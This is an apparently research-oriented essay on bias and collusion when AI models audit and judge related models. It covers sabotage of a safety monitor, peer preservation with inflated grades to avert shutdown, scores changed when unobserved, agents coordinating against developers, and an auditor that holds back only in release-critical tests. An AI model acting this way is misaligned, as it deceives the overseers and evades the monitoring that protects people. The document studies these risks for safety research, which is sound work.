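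The saboteurs did not try to hide. One of them, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, replaced its lists of warning signs with empty ones. But only one of the three stood out in the agent's summary report and average scores, and the other two looked much like the harmless models. A human researcher then spent up to two hours on the results, read some of the highest-scoring transcripts, and correctly identified all five models.

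The two misses seem to have happened because the agent summarized its overall findings badly, not because it shared training with the models it tested. Its scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. That evidence was then lost in averages over thousands of conversations, partly because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out without human help.

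The experiment also leaves out the case in which kinship should matter most, where the auditor and the target share the same fault. The researchers trained the fault into the targets but not into the auditor. A direct test would train it into both, then check whether that auditor finds it less often than an unaltered one. The researchers also used the version of Sonnet 4.5 from which all five models descended to measure how often each model sabotaged its work. Any subtle sabotage that this version could not recognize would be missing from those measurements too.

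Anthropic's September 2026 system card lists seven potential blind spots in its audit:

- simulated scenarios that differ from real use
- flaws in the sandboxes, the isolated computers on which targets work
- very long tasks
- several models working together
- languages other than English
- subtle misbehavior after a user has broken the safety rules
- tasks that are impossible without breaking out of the sandbox

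The list omits shared training, although Mythos 5 was both an auditor and the judge of the new Mythos 5.1. In scenarios with several models, the auditor also plays the other models, so one model family can supply every participant.

Two details make the omission less serious. People wrote most of the scenario descriptions, which reduces the risk that the audit skips a subject because no Claude model thought of it. The results also do not suggest that the auditor, Mythos 5, favored itself. It scored worse on overall misaligned behavior than both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, so any leniency was too small to hide those differences.

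Anthropic also uses such assessments to make decisions about risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment is unlikely in its models. The company's own alignment assessment is one of four lines of support for this claim, so a flaw that affected every related auditor would weaken the argument but not remove all its support. Another section contains Claude's review of the risk assessment.

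Outsiders have reviewed some of this work, but mostly by reading documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was, without testing the models. Reviewers who only read documents can find weak reasoning, but they are unlikely to find a fault that the audit never brought out.

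A better check is for developers to test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025 and published their findings that August. Anthropic used its Claude-based auditor on four OpenAI models and on its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It reported that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as the Claude models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

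A Claude auditor therefore ranked a competitor's model level with or above its own relatives, and found a common fault in them. This is evidence against strong favoritism, although a smaller bias could still have made the Claude models look somewhat better than they were. OpenAI ran different tests on the two Claude models, including tests for false statements and for resistance to attempts to break their safety rules, so the exercise produced the scores aa and ab, with Claude as family a, but no matching ba and bb. OpenAI cautioned that the results did not allow exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

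### Reasons to use a related auditor

In-house auditors can use data and model features that outsiders cannot. In Anthropic's September audit, the target was sometimes given copies of the company's real codebases or started partway through a real session from internal use. The auditor could also insert text into Mythos 5.1's private reasoning, a feature that Anthropic does not offer commercial users.

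Developers can also examine the target's internal activity. Anthropic had an investigator review the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts using tools that read this activity. According to cheema, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that the system card does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

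Most of this access belongs to the company, not the auditor model. Anthropic could in principle give another developer's model the same codebases and control over the target. One obstacle is confidentiality, since the code would pass through a competitor's servers. An open-weight auditor run on Anthropic's own computers would avoid that problem, though it might be less skilled.

Skill is a stronger argument for using a related model. A leading developer's best auditor may well be its own newest model, and the developer can remove that model's refusals, which it cannot do with a competitor's. Mythos Preview audited itself more effectively than the older Opus 4.6 audited it, but both are Claude models, so the comparison does not show whether an equally capable model from another developer would do better or worse.

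A related auditor might also know the target's weaknesses because it shares them. For example, a model that guesses passwords itself could quickly think of using a login screen as a test, provided it regards the guessing as wrong. However, much of the useful knowledge can be written down. Anthropic gives its auditor a reference library that includes example transcripts and information about how the company uses Claude, and an unrelated model could read the same library.

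There is only weak evidence that shared training gives a model special insight into the model being tested. In experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave better advice than GPT-5.5 did on how to keep audits of GPT-5.5 on their assigned subject.

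## Tacit collusion between tester and tested

An auditor with the same blind spots as its target misses faults because it does not recognize them. It might also recognize a fault but let it pass because the target is a related model. This leniency is tacit collusion if it serves a goal both models share and they have neither agreed on it nor communicated about it. The term comes from economics, where the evidence for tacit collusion is much stronger than it is in audits.

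### How prices stay high without an agreement

Competing firms can keep prices high by making a secret agreement, which is usually illegal. They can also do it without one, if each firm expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose that two sellers of the same product would together earn a profit of π per month at a high price, split equally. A seller who slightly undercuts the other takes almost all of π for one month, but then the other cuts its price too, and both earn about nothing from then on. If a seller values next month's profit at δ times this month's, keeping the price high is worth

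π/2 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/2) / (1 − δ).

This is at least π, the gain from undercutting, when δ is ½ or more. High prices can therefore last without an agreement if both sellers care enough about the future. If they will meet only once, δ is 0 and undercutting pays.

Pricing software can learn to collude tacitly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested simple learning algorithms in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a while and then gradually returning to cooperation.

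Language models don't need the long training that those algorithms did. In the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two models each set prices for a different firm and were told to maximize its long-term profit. The models saw past prices but could not send messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The study's 2026 version reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

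Fish and colleagues also tested why the models kept prices high. They restarted a simulation from an earlier point and replaced a model's written reasoning with text from another run, which advised against starting a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding a price war was at least part of the cause.

These experiments show that models can cooperate at other people's expense without being told to and without exchanging messages, and that small changes in a prompt can affect how much they cooperate. Both points could apply to audits, but the incentives do not carry over. A seller profits from high prices and can punish a rival who cuts them, while an auditor normally gains nothing when a target scores well. The auditor and target may also meet only once, and the target cannot retaliate because researchers reset it before each conversation.

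Tacit collusion in an audit would therefore need another motive, such as a goal that both models acquired in training. Developers could also accidentally recreate the sellers' incentives by training an auditor and a target together over many rounds. If they rewarded the auditor for smooth conversations and the target for good scores, both models could get more reward by keeping the test easy.

### What an auditor would need

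An auditor can favor a related target only if it recognizes the target or its kind, is disposed to favor it, and has enough freedom to make the test easier. Recognition is easy if the auditor's instructions name the target. Otherwise, the auditor has to identify the target from its writing, which models do unreliably. The auditor usually has enough freedom, because a seed instruction lets it choose the story, the tone and the amount of pressure.

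In the refund audit, the auditor could end the conversation after the target's first refusal instead of going back to try a gentler request. The judge could treat the second request as new information and give the target a 4 for sycophancy instead of a 6. The target could help a lenient auditor by explaining at length why refund limits matter, which would make a short test look thorough. Any of these could also happen in an honest audit.

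Real favoritism could have only a small effect on average scores. Suppose auditors from two families each recognize a related target in 30% of audits and lower its score for bad behavior by 2 points in those audits. The average falls by only 0.6 points. If scores varied as much as in Slater and colleagues' sycophancy audits, researchers would need about 80 audits of each pairing to detect this drop reliably, four times as many as that study ran.

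Several other causes could produce the same scores:

- With correlated errors, the auditor never notices the fault.
- With self-preference, the judge gives a higher score to text that resembles its own, whatever happens to the target afterwards.
- A polite auditor may accept a refusal from any target, related or not.
- An auditor may hold back because of its instructions, as in Lim and Neo's audits, where it had been told to observe rather than provoke.

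When one auditor compares two targets, the effects of its politeness and cautious instructions mostly cancel out, because both targets get the same easy treatment. Favoritism toward models related to the auditor still biases the comparison, whether the auditor goes easier on them or presses unrelated targets harder than usual.

### Models that protect other models

No known study has shown an auditor going easier on models from its own family in a real audit. When Grok audited itself in the experiments by Slater and colleagues, its scores showed no consistent leniency. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which a model had to grade another model or manage its files.

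In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues at Berkeley reported that models sometimes resist the shutdown of other models, a behavior they called peer preservation. They tested eight models in six scenarios. In one, a model called the critic graded another agent's financial report. The figures showed steady losses, so the company's rules required a C, and a C would lead to the agent's shutdown. In another, the critic had to move recent files off a server before the server closed. The researchers tested whether it would also save the other agent's weights, which were too old to qualify.

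The researchers also varied how well the two agents had worked together, using trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. This history appeared in a company file, the critic's instructions or a stored memory. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that protecting the other agent "was not mentioned in the prompt at all" (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Fortune also reported that some critics graded accurately when they thought people were watching and changed the scores when they thought nobody was.

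An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated some of these tests on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, the critics again protected trusted partners more than distrusted ones. The rates were less consistent than this pattern. Some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter and colleagues also got different rates when they reran that model with the same setup.

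The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the critics did not protect the employee significantly more or less than they protected an AI agent. With 50 runs per condition, a single comparison could miss a difference of nearly 20 points, so a moderate preference for AI agents remains possible. Still, the result suggests that the models were reluctant to harm a colleague, rather than loyal to other AI systems. This fits one of the explanations in Duke University's *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026), that models may extend their training against causing harm to the deletion of another model.

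In these experiments, the critic knew which agent it was grading, how the two had worked together and what a low grade would lead to. An auditor usually knows much less, and its job is to draw out bad behavior rather than grade finished work. The replication also varied trust rather than model family, so it cannot show whether a model protects its own family more than others. But it does show that a model may inflate a grade to protect the agent being graded, which matters most when models are used as judges.

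### Leniency without a motive

Models can also be lenient toward their own work without trying to protect anyone. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models write code or take actions and then rate the results. In one condition, the rating request came in the same conversation, so the work appeared as what the model had just done. In the other, the same work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

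The models often rated their own work higher in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one, especially when the work was bad. In one test, correct code outscored incorrect code 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when the model rated its code in the same reply that contained it. In another test, the models were five times as likely in the same conversation as in a new one to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

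Simply telling a model that it had written the code typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias was much weaker when another model had written the work. Khullar and colleagues conclude that failures resembling collusion can arise in models that are not scheming, so such failures are poor evidence of a hidden plan. Petri avoids the conditions for this bias because its judge reads the finished transcript in a new context.

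An earlier exchange about a different piece of work can have a similar effect. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), models checked work after reading either a past episode of auditing and repair or unrelated text of the same length. Their false-alarm rate was 3.6 to 8.8 percentage points lower after the past audit, depending on the model, and it fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Telling one model outright to be lenient had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. An auditor that has already processed a target's correction of one mistake might therefore judge the target more leniently, whether or not the two models are related.

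### The case for concern and the simpler explanation

Collusion is a concern because developers often use related models as auditor, judge and target. If training gave these models a common goal that nobody had noticed, the auditor would have a reason to let the target pass, because the target could pursue that goal after its release. Khullar and colleagues recount an earlier suggestion by other researchers that a scheming model might not report an action once it inferred that a copy of itself was responsible. It could do this without any message from the copy, and the transcript might contain nothing suspicious.

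*Peer preservation in LLMs* cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents set up their own message board and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The agents coordinated explicitly, so this was not tacit collusion, but it shows that agents under test will sometimes cooperate against their developer's wishes.

The counterargument is that shared training is a simpler explanation than collusion for a model's leniency toward related models. Collusion requires the tester to recognize a related model, be disposed to help it and have a way to do so, while a shared blind spot requires only that neither model learned to notice a problem. Little leniency has been found so far, either. Claude Mythos 5 gave itself worse scores than it gave its successor, and Anthropic's Claude-based auditor rated OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as the Claude models.

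The simpler explanation is more convincing for current models, but it is less reassuring about future ones because average scores are a poor way to look for collusion. A blind spot affects a particular fault wherever it appears, but a colluding auditor could test honestly in a thousand minor scenarios and hold back only in the few that might stop a release, leaving the audit's average almost unchanged.

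### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers can test for collusion by changing what the auditor believes about the target while keeping the target the same. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Auditor falsely told that the target is a relative | Auditor told that a bad result means shutdown | Auditor's written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | Easier test | Easier still, mainly for supposed relatives | May mention protecting a relative |
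| Shared blind spots | No change | No change | Does not mention the missed fault |
| Preference for a familiar style | Little change | No change | May praise the target's replies |
| Reluctance to cause harm | No change | Easier for every target | May mention harm to the target |
| Politeness | No change | Little change | Accepts refusals from any target |

In addition to the target's score, researchers running these tests should record whether the auditor made the request specified in the seed instruction and how many times it tried again after a refusal, since an auditor could hold back at either point.

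Existing experiments with false model labels involve reviewers and judges rather than auditors, and they show no general tendency for models to favor their own family. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* asked three open-weight models whether to accept a piece of code or test it first, changing only the name of the model that had supposedly submitted it. OpenAI's gpt-oss accepted code most readily under OpenAI names. Qwen, when instructed in English, accepted it most readily under Anthropic names and least readily under Qwen names. Its bias against Qwen names disappeared when the instructions were in Polish.

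Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models to see whether they scored a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the results, the increase was less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for Haiku 4.5. A label can also change scores through reputation. If an auditor has read that a model family is safe, it may press that family less without wanting to protect it. Researchers should check whether auditors from other families respond the same way to the label.

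In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three judge models what would follow from their scores. In one version low scores would lead to retraining, in another to permanent shutdown, and in a third high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The judges then labeled fixed responses as safe or unsafe. On questions from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the largest drop in unsafe verdicts was DeepSeek-R1's on subtly harmful responses, from 33.1% to 23.3%.

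That drop occurred in the version about release, where a judge trying to protect the public should have become stricter. A wish to save the model from shutdown cannot explain it either. The overall effect is also less consistent than the study's summary suggests. In the full results, verdicts on HarmBench were softer in 30 of 36 comparisons and stricter in 3. On WildGuard, another benchmark, they were softer in 16 of 36 and stricter in 13.

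A test for collusion would have to vary kinship, which Gupta and colleagues did not do. Suppose a threat of shutdown lowers sycophancy scores by 0.5 points for targets labeled as unrelated and by 2 points for targets labeled as relatives. A general reluctance to cause harm could explain the first 0.5 points. Neither that reluctance nor a shared blind spot would explain the extra 1.5 points, which would depend on supposed kinship.

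If an auditor wrote in its reasoning that it was sparing a related model, that would be strong evidence of favoritism, but the absence of such a statement is little evidence of impartiality. In the peer-preservation replication, Kimi K2.5 acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and justified its actions in 99% of the transcripts where it misbehaved. By contrast, a keyword search of 4,560 reasoning records from Gupta and colleagues' experiment found no mention of the consequences, even though some of the verdicts had changed.

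Reasoning that mentions kinship may also describe the decision rather than cause it. Fish and colleagues' method could help distinguish the two. Researchers could restart an audit just before the point where the auditor gave up, replace its reasoning about a relative with neutral reasoning from another run, and see whether the auditor continues.

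## When the judge scores its own kind

Even an honest and skillful auditor cannot prevent the judge from favoring a target that is the same model as the judge (self-preference) or a close relative (family preference). Both preferences are hard to measure because a judge that gives the top score to its own answer, or to a relative's, may be right.

### Strictness, quality and bias

Suppose judge A wrote one of three answers and scores all three on a 10-point scale. Two judges that wrote none of the answers also score them.

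| Answer | Judge A | Average of the outside judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 9 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Second model's | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Third model's | 5 | 4 | +1 |

Judge A puts its own answer 3.5 points above the average of the other two. The outside judges also think it is the best, by 2 points, so A is partly right. A is also lenient in general, since it scores the other models' answers one point higher than the outside judges do. Its score for its own answer is 2.5 points above theirs. One of those points is leniency, and the remaining 1.5 are self-preference:

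self-preference = (A's score for its own answer − outside average for that answer) − (A's average for the other answers − outside average for those answers).

In the formula for audit scores, A's leniency is part of J, so it cancels when two targets are compared. Self-preference does not cancel, because it is part of TJ.

The calculation works only if the outside judges are about as capable as A. If A noticed a correct detail that weaker judges missed, the 1.5 points would reflect more accurate judging, not bias. The calculation can also mislead when a judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A judge that gives everything a 6 will seem to favor its own answer when that answer is weak and to undervalue it when it is strong.

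Outside judges can also share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model judges with human raters on the same samples. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated much more strongly with text length (0.87) than the human ratings did (0.44). The judges' ratings of a model's behavior also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings did not. Adding more judges does not remove a bias they all share, so the formula measures how far a judge departs from other models, which may also be wrong.

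### The early claim

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues had models judge news summaries. They reported that models could recognize their own summaries and favored them, and that better recognition correlated with stronger preference. This raised the possibility that recognition causes the preference.

Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation the same year. They measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a given model to predict, and found that judges rated low-perplexity texts more highly than people did. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. If familiarity is the cause, a judge would favor any text that resembled its own, even without identifying the author.

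Some early tests did not check whether the judge's own answer was better. Later tests used only cases where the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, so that any vote for it looked like bias.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore had the judge make each comparison twice, first between its own wrong answer and a better one, then with its own answer replaced by another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

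Across 37,448 comparisons, the second run accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have reported. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior summaries, although another model, GPT-5, had decided which summaries were inferior.

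Most of the judges were small or old by 2026 standards, and the remaining bias tended to increase with model size. The table shows this trend for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own wrong answer | Extra votes compared with another model's wrong answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
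| 14 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| 72 | 62.0% | 19.3 |

The largest model got only 50 of the questions wrong, so its figure is rough, but the trend is clear. The 89.6% is therefore no reassurance to anyone who uses a leading model as a judge. It shows that much of what looked like favoritism was poor judgment, which harms comparisons less because it affects all targets' wrong answers.

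### Judging against a checklist

A more precise scoring guide might leave a judge less room for favoritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this by having 12 models each judge answers from all 12. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on individual requirements, and a program could check the verdicts for two sets of tasks. One set had simple instructions such as avoiding commas, and the other had 5,685 tests of computer code.

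For requirements that an answer had failed, the researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no bias. On the simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

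GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. It was right about 97% of all the tests, so even a modest error rate on its own code would produce a large ratio. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by difficulty to check whether GPT-5's code was harder to judge, and the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. However, if GPT-5 is especially prone to miss a certain bug both when writing code and when judging it, passing that bug would still count as self-preference.

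They also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more subjective criteria. Because no program could check these verdicts, they compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different families and adjusted for how strict that judge usually was. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5, and Llama 4 Maverick marked itself slightly too low.

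These figures depend on which outside judges count as comparable. The weakest judge marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points, but the two Claude judges gave it 1.0 and 1.9 extra points. Compared with those two, GPT-5 favored itself by about 3 points.

Judges did not consistently favor models from their own family. Gemma 3 4B favored its two larger relatives by 8.5 and 5.8 points, but GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B each marked the other down slightly. The two larger Gemma models overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but four unrelated Llama and Qwen judges also overrated it, by 3.2 to 4.9 points. A tendency to overrate weak models therefore explains these scores better than family preference does.

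### Ranking medical answers without names

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for self-preference in recent models. Eight models answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown in random order without the models' names. The table compares the average rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven gave them, where 1 is best.

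| Model | Place given by the other judges | Place given by itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.67 | 1.73 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.65 | 1.43 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.61 | 5.88 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 4.02 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.47 | 3.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.03 | 6.71 | 0.32 |

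Every judge favored its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself first almost every time, but the other judges also ranked it best, so its measured bias could only be small.

Careless judging cannot explain the largest differences. A judge that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5, which would look like favoritism if the other judges ranked them near the bottom. This could explain the Qwen results. But the other judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answers an average rank of 4.67, so if Sol had ranked at random, there would have been almost no difference. Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.73.

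The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on several criteria, and these scores show why a measure of bias has to account for how strict each judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, so it was probably strict rather than modest.

Hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce the judges' bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names to the judges on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

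Judges also placed their family's two answers, their own and their relative's, an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's own answers, but combining it with the 1.22 from the main result separates the two preferences. Let x be the preference for a judge's own answers and y the preference for its relative's, both measured against judges from other families. The family average gives (x + y)/2 = 1.27. One of the seven outside judges in the main result is a relative, which gives x − y/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives about 1.4 places for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for its relative's, so judges in this experiment favored a relative almost as much as themselves.

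Ansari and colleagues do not yet have physicians' ratings of the answers. If physicians agreed with the two GPT judges about what makes a good answer, some of the judges' apparent bias would be good judgment. It seems unlikely, though, that all eight models happen to judge best when judging themselves.

### Judging choices that have no writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, came to the opposite conclusion about judging without names. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and had each model choose 20 that would work well together. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The sentences were already written, so a set contained nothing in the style of the model that chose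 it. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average, partly because some of those sets were good. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, and nearly every other judge also gave them high scores. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05, when they left out two judges that gave nearly all sets one of two adjacent scores.

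Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is zero. In an analysis that kept all ten judges and allowed each its own degree of self-preference, the average was still not significant, but the judges varied widely, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Some probably favored their own choices while others rated them lower. This is still hard to reconcile with the medical results, where all eight judges leaned in the same direction.

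Style is one possible explanation for the difference. The medical answers were ordinary prose with each model's phrasing and formatting, and the story sets had none of that. If judges favor their own way of writing, the bias should persist when names are hidden and disappear when the writing is removed, as it did in the two studies. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference in their experiments had little to do with perplexity and more to do with output length and a judge's ability to recognize its own work, which counts against familiar wording as the main cause.

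The judging methods also differed. The medical judges saw eight answers side by side, while the story judges scored one set at a time. When Pombal and colleagues compared these methods on the same tasks, side-by-side comparison produced considerably more self-preference. The difference in method could therefore explain at least part of the conflict, even if style had no effect.

Medical answers also make factual claims. A model that treats a certain drug as the right first choice will recommend it and then favor answers that recommend it. Story elements are less a matter of right or wrong. They still leave room for taste, but a shared taste did not produce self-preference on average.

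The evidence does not show which of these matters most. Researchers could find out by having an unrelated model rewrite the medical answers in one style, then having judges rank them together and also score them separately. Until then, the story experiment is a poor reason to trust a related judge, because the conversations in an audit are full of the target's own writing.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

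Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of labels. They paired a judge's own set with another model's set that the judge had earlier scored about equally. They then told the judge that each set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true.

| Actual author | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
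| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted scores by 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled "your own". Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for work labeled as its own without lowering the others, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the others. The true author made almost no difference, partly because the researchers had chosen sets that the judge liked equally.

In a second test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by only 0.20 points out of 10 and lowered scores for feasibility. Real names can have the opposite effect, as they did with the medical answers, perhaps because the judge also associates a name with a reputation.

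When Anthropic tested whether its models favor transcripts labeled as Claude's, most of the recent large ones showed hardly any bias. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a noticeable amount in three of the four versions of the test, and Haiku 4.5 showed more when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Anthropic had a small model that was not among the judges write all the transcripts, so that no judge could recognize its own work. The test therefore measures only the effect of the label. It does not measure whether a Claude judge favors real, unlabeled Claude transcripts, which is the bias that Ansari and colleagues found.

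Anthropic cites an earlier self-preference test to argue that a judge's biases had little influence on another assessment. In that assessment, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 judged how well four Claude models, including Opus 4.6, followed the company's guidelines for their behavior. The judge scored Mythos Preview above all three older models on 8 of 15 measures, so it did not strongly favor itself. Because all four were Claude models, the comparison could not show whether the judge favored Claude models over others.

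### Judging work in the same conversation

Khullar and colleagues found that models rated work more leniently in the conversation that produced it than in a new one. A preference for a certain style cannot explain this self-attribution bias, because the work was the same in both conversations. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 leaked a company's confidential documents. It rated the leak's risk at 0 out of 10 in the conversation where it happened, but sometimes at 9 or 10 when the researchers described the leak in a new conversation. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

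Khullar and colleagues found that simply stating who wrote something had a small effect, which is consistent with the label experiment by Chae and colleagues. The difference was typically up to about 5% of the scale in the tests by Khullar and colleagues and about 7% in those by Chae and colleagues. Khullar and colleagues saw the effect as small because the conversation itself had a much larger one.

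A separate judge like Petri's avoids this bias, but an auditor may not. If the auditor has to decide during the audit whether its scenario is convincing or whether it has pressed the target hard enough, it is rating its own messages in the conversation that contains them. Tests on stored examples can miss the problem. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 separated good code from bad almost perfectly when another model had written it, even in the format that biased judgments of a model's own work.

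### Changing only the judge

Self-preference is only one reason judges disagree. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used Garak, an open-source program that tries known attacks on a model and counts how many succeed. They held about 23,000 attacks and replies from three target models fixed and changed only the evaluator that decided whether each attack had worked. Garak's default evaluators and a Grok 4.1 judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 types of attack, and on 97% in one type.

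Most of that disagreement comes from comparing a language model with simple rules, since 82% of Garak's evaluators only look for certain words or patterns. Language models agreed more with each other. Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference after checking that it matched a human on 93% of 200 replies.

| Evaluator | Agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Garak's default evaluators | 72% |
| Phi-4 | 82% |
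| GPT-4o | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 | 89% |
| Majority vote of the three models | 88% |

GPT-4o comes from the same developer as the reference model but agreed with it less often than Grok did, so there is no sign of family preference here. The gap between the two judges was wider on some types of attack than on average. On attempts to make a target repeat memorized text, Grok agreed with the reference 79% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. Uncertainty about the true success rate depended more on the type of attack than on the target, which helps when comparing targets.

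*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to check four specialized safety judges on replies from four targets under five kinds of attack. Average accuracy was only slightly better than chance and depended on the target. For plain harmful requests, one judge correctly labeled 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of replies from a larger Gemma model. A judge whose accuracy differs between targets can change how they rank, even if it is unrelated to any of them.

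The title exaggerates how bad judges are in general. People labeled only replies that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges were also older and more specialized than the models that now judge audits. But the four judges' mistakes overlapped in a way that may apply more widely. In some subjects they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, and when three of them misjudged a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

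A panel of judges therefore reduces only some errors. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families, self-preference fell but did not disappear, because each model still voted on its own work. The majority vote in the Garak experiment did slightly worse than the best single judge.

### The judge in an audit

In an audit, the judge may be related to the auditor, to a target or to both. The consequences depend on which targets a researcher compares.

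| The judge is related to | What could happen | Effect on a comparison of two targets |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor only | The judge accepts the auditor's story too readily and rates clumsy audits as convincing | Mostly cancels, but bad audits stay in the results |
| One target | The judge excuses that target's behavior | The related target looks better |
| Both targets | The judge excuses both | Family preference mostly cancels, but a judge's preference for itself does not |
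| The auditor and one target | The judge excuses the target and overlooks weak tests of it | The related target looks better, and the audit-quality grades may not reveal why |

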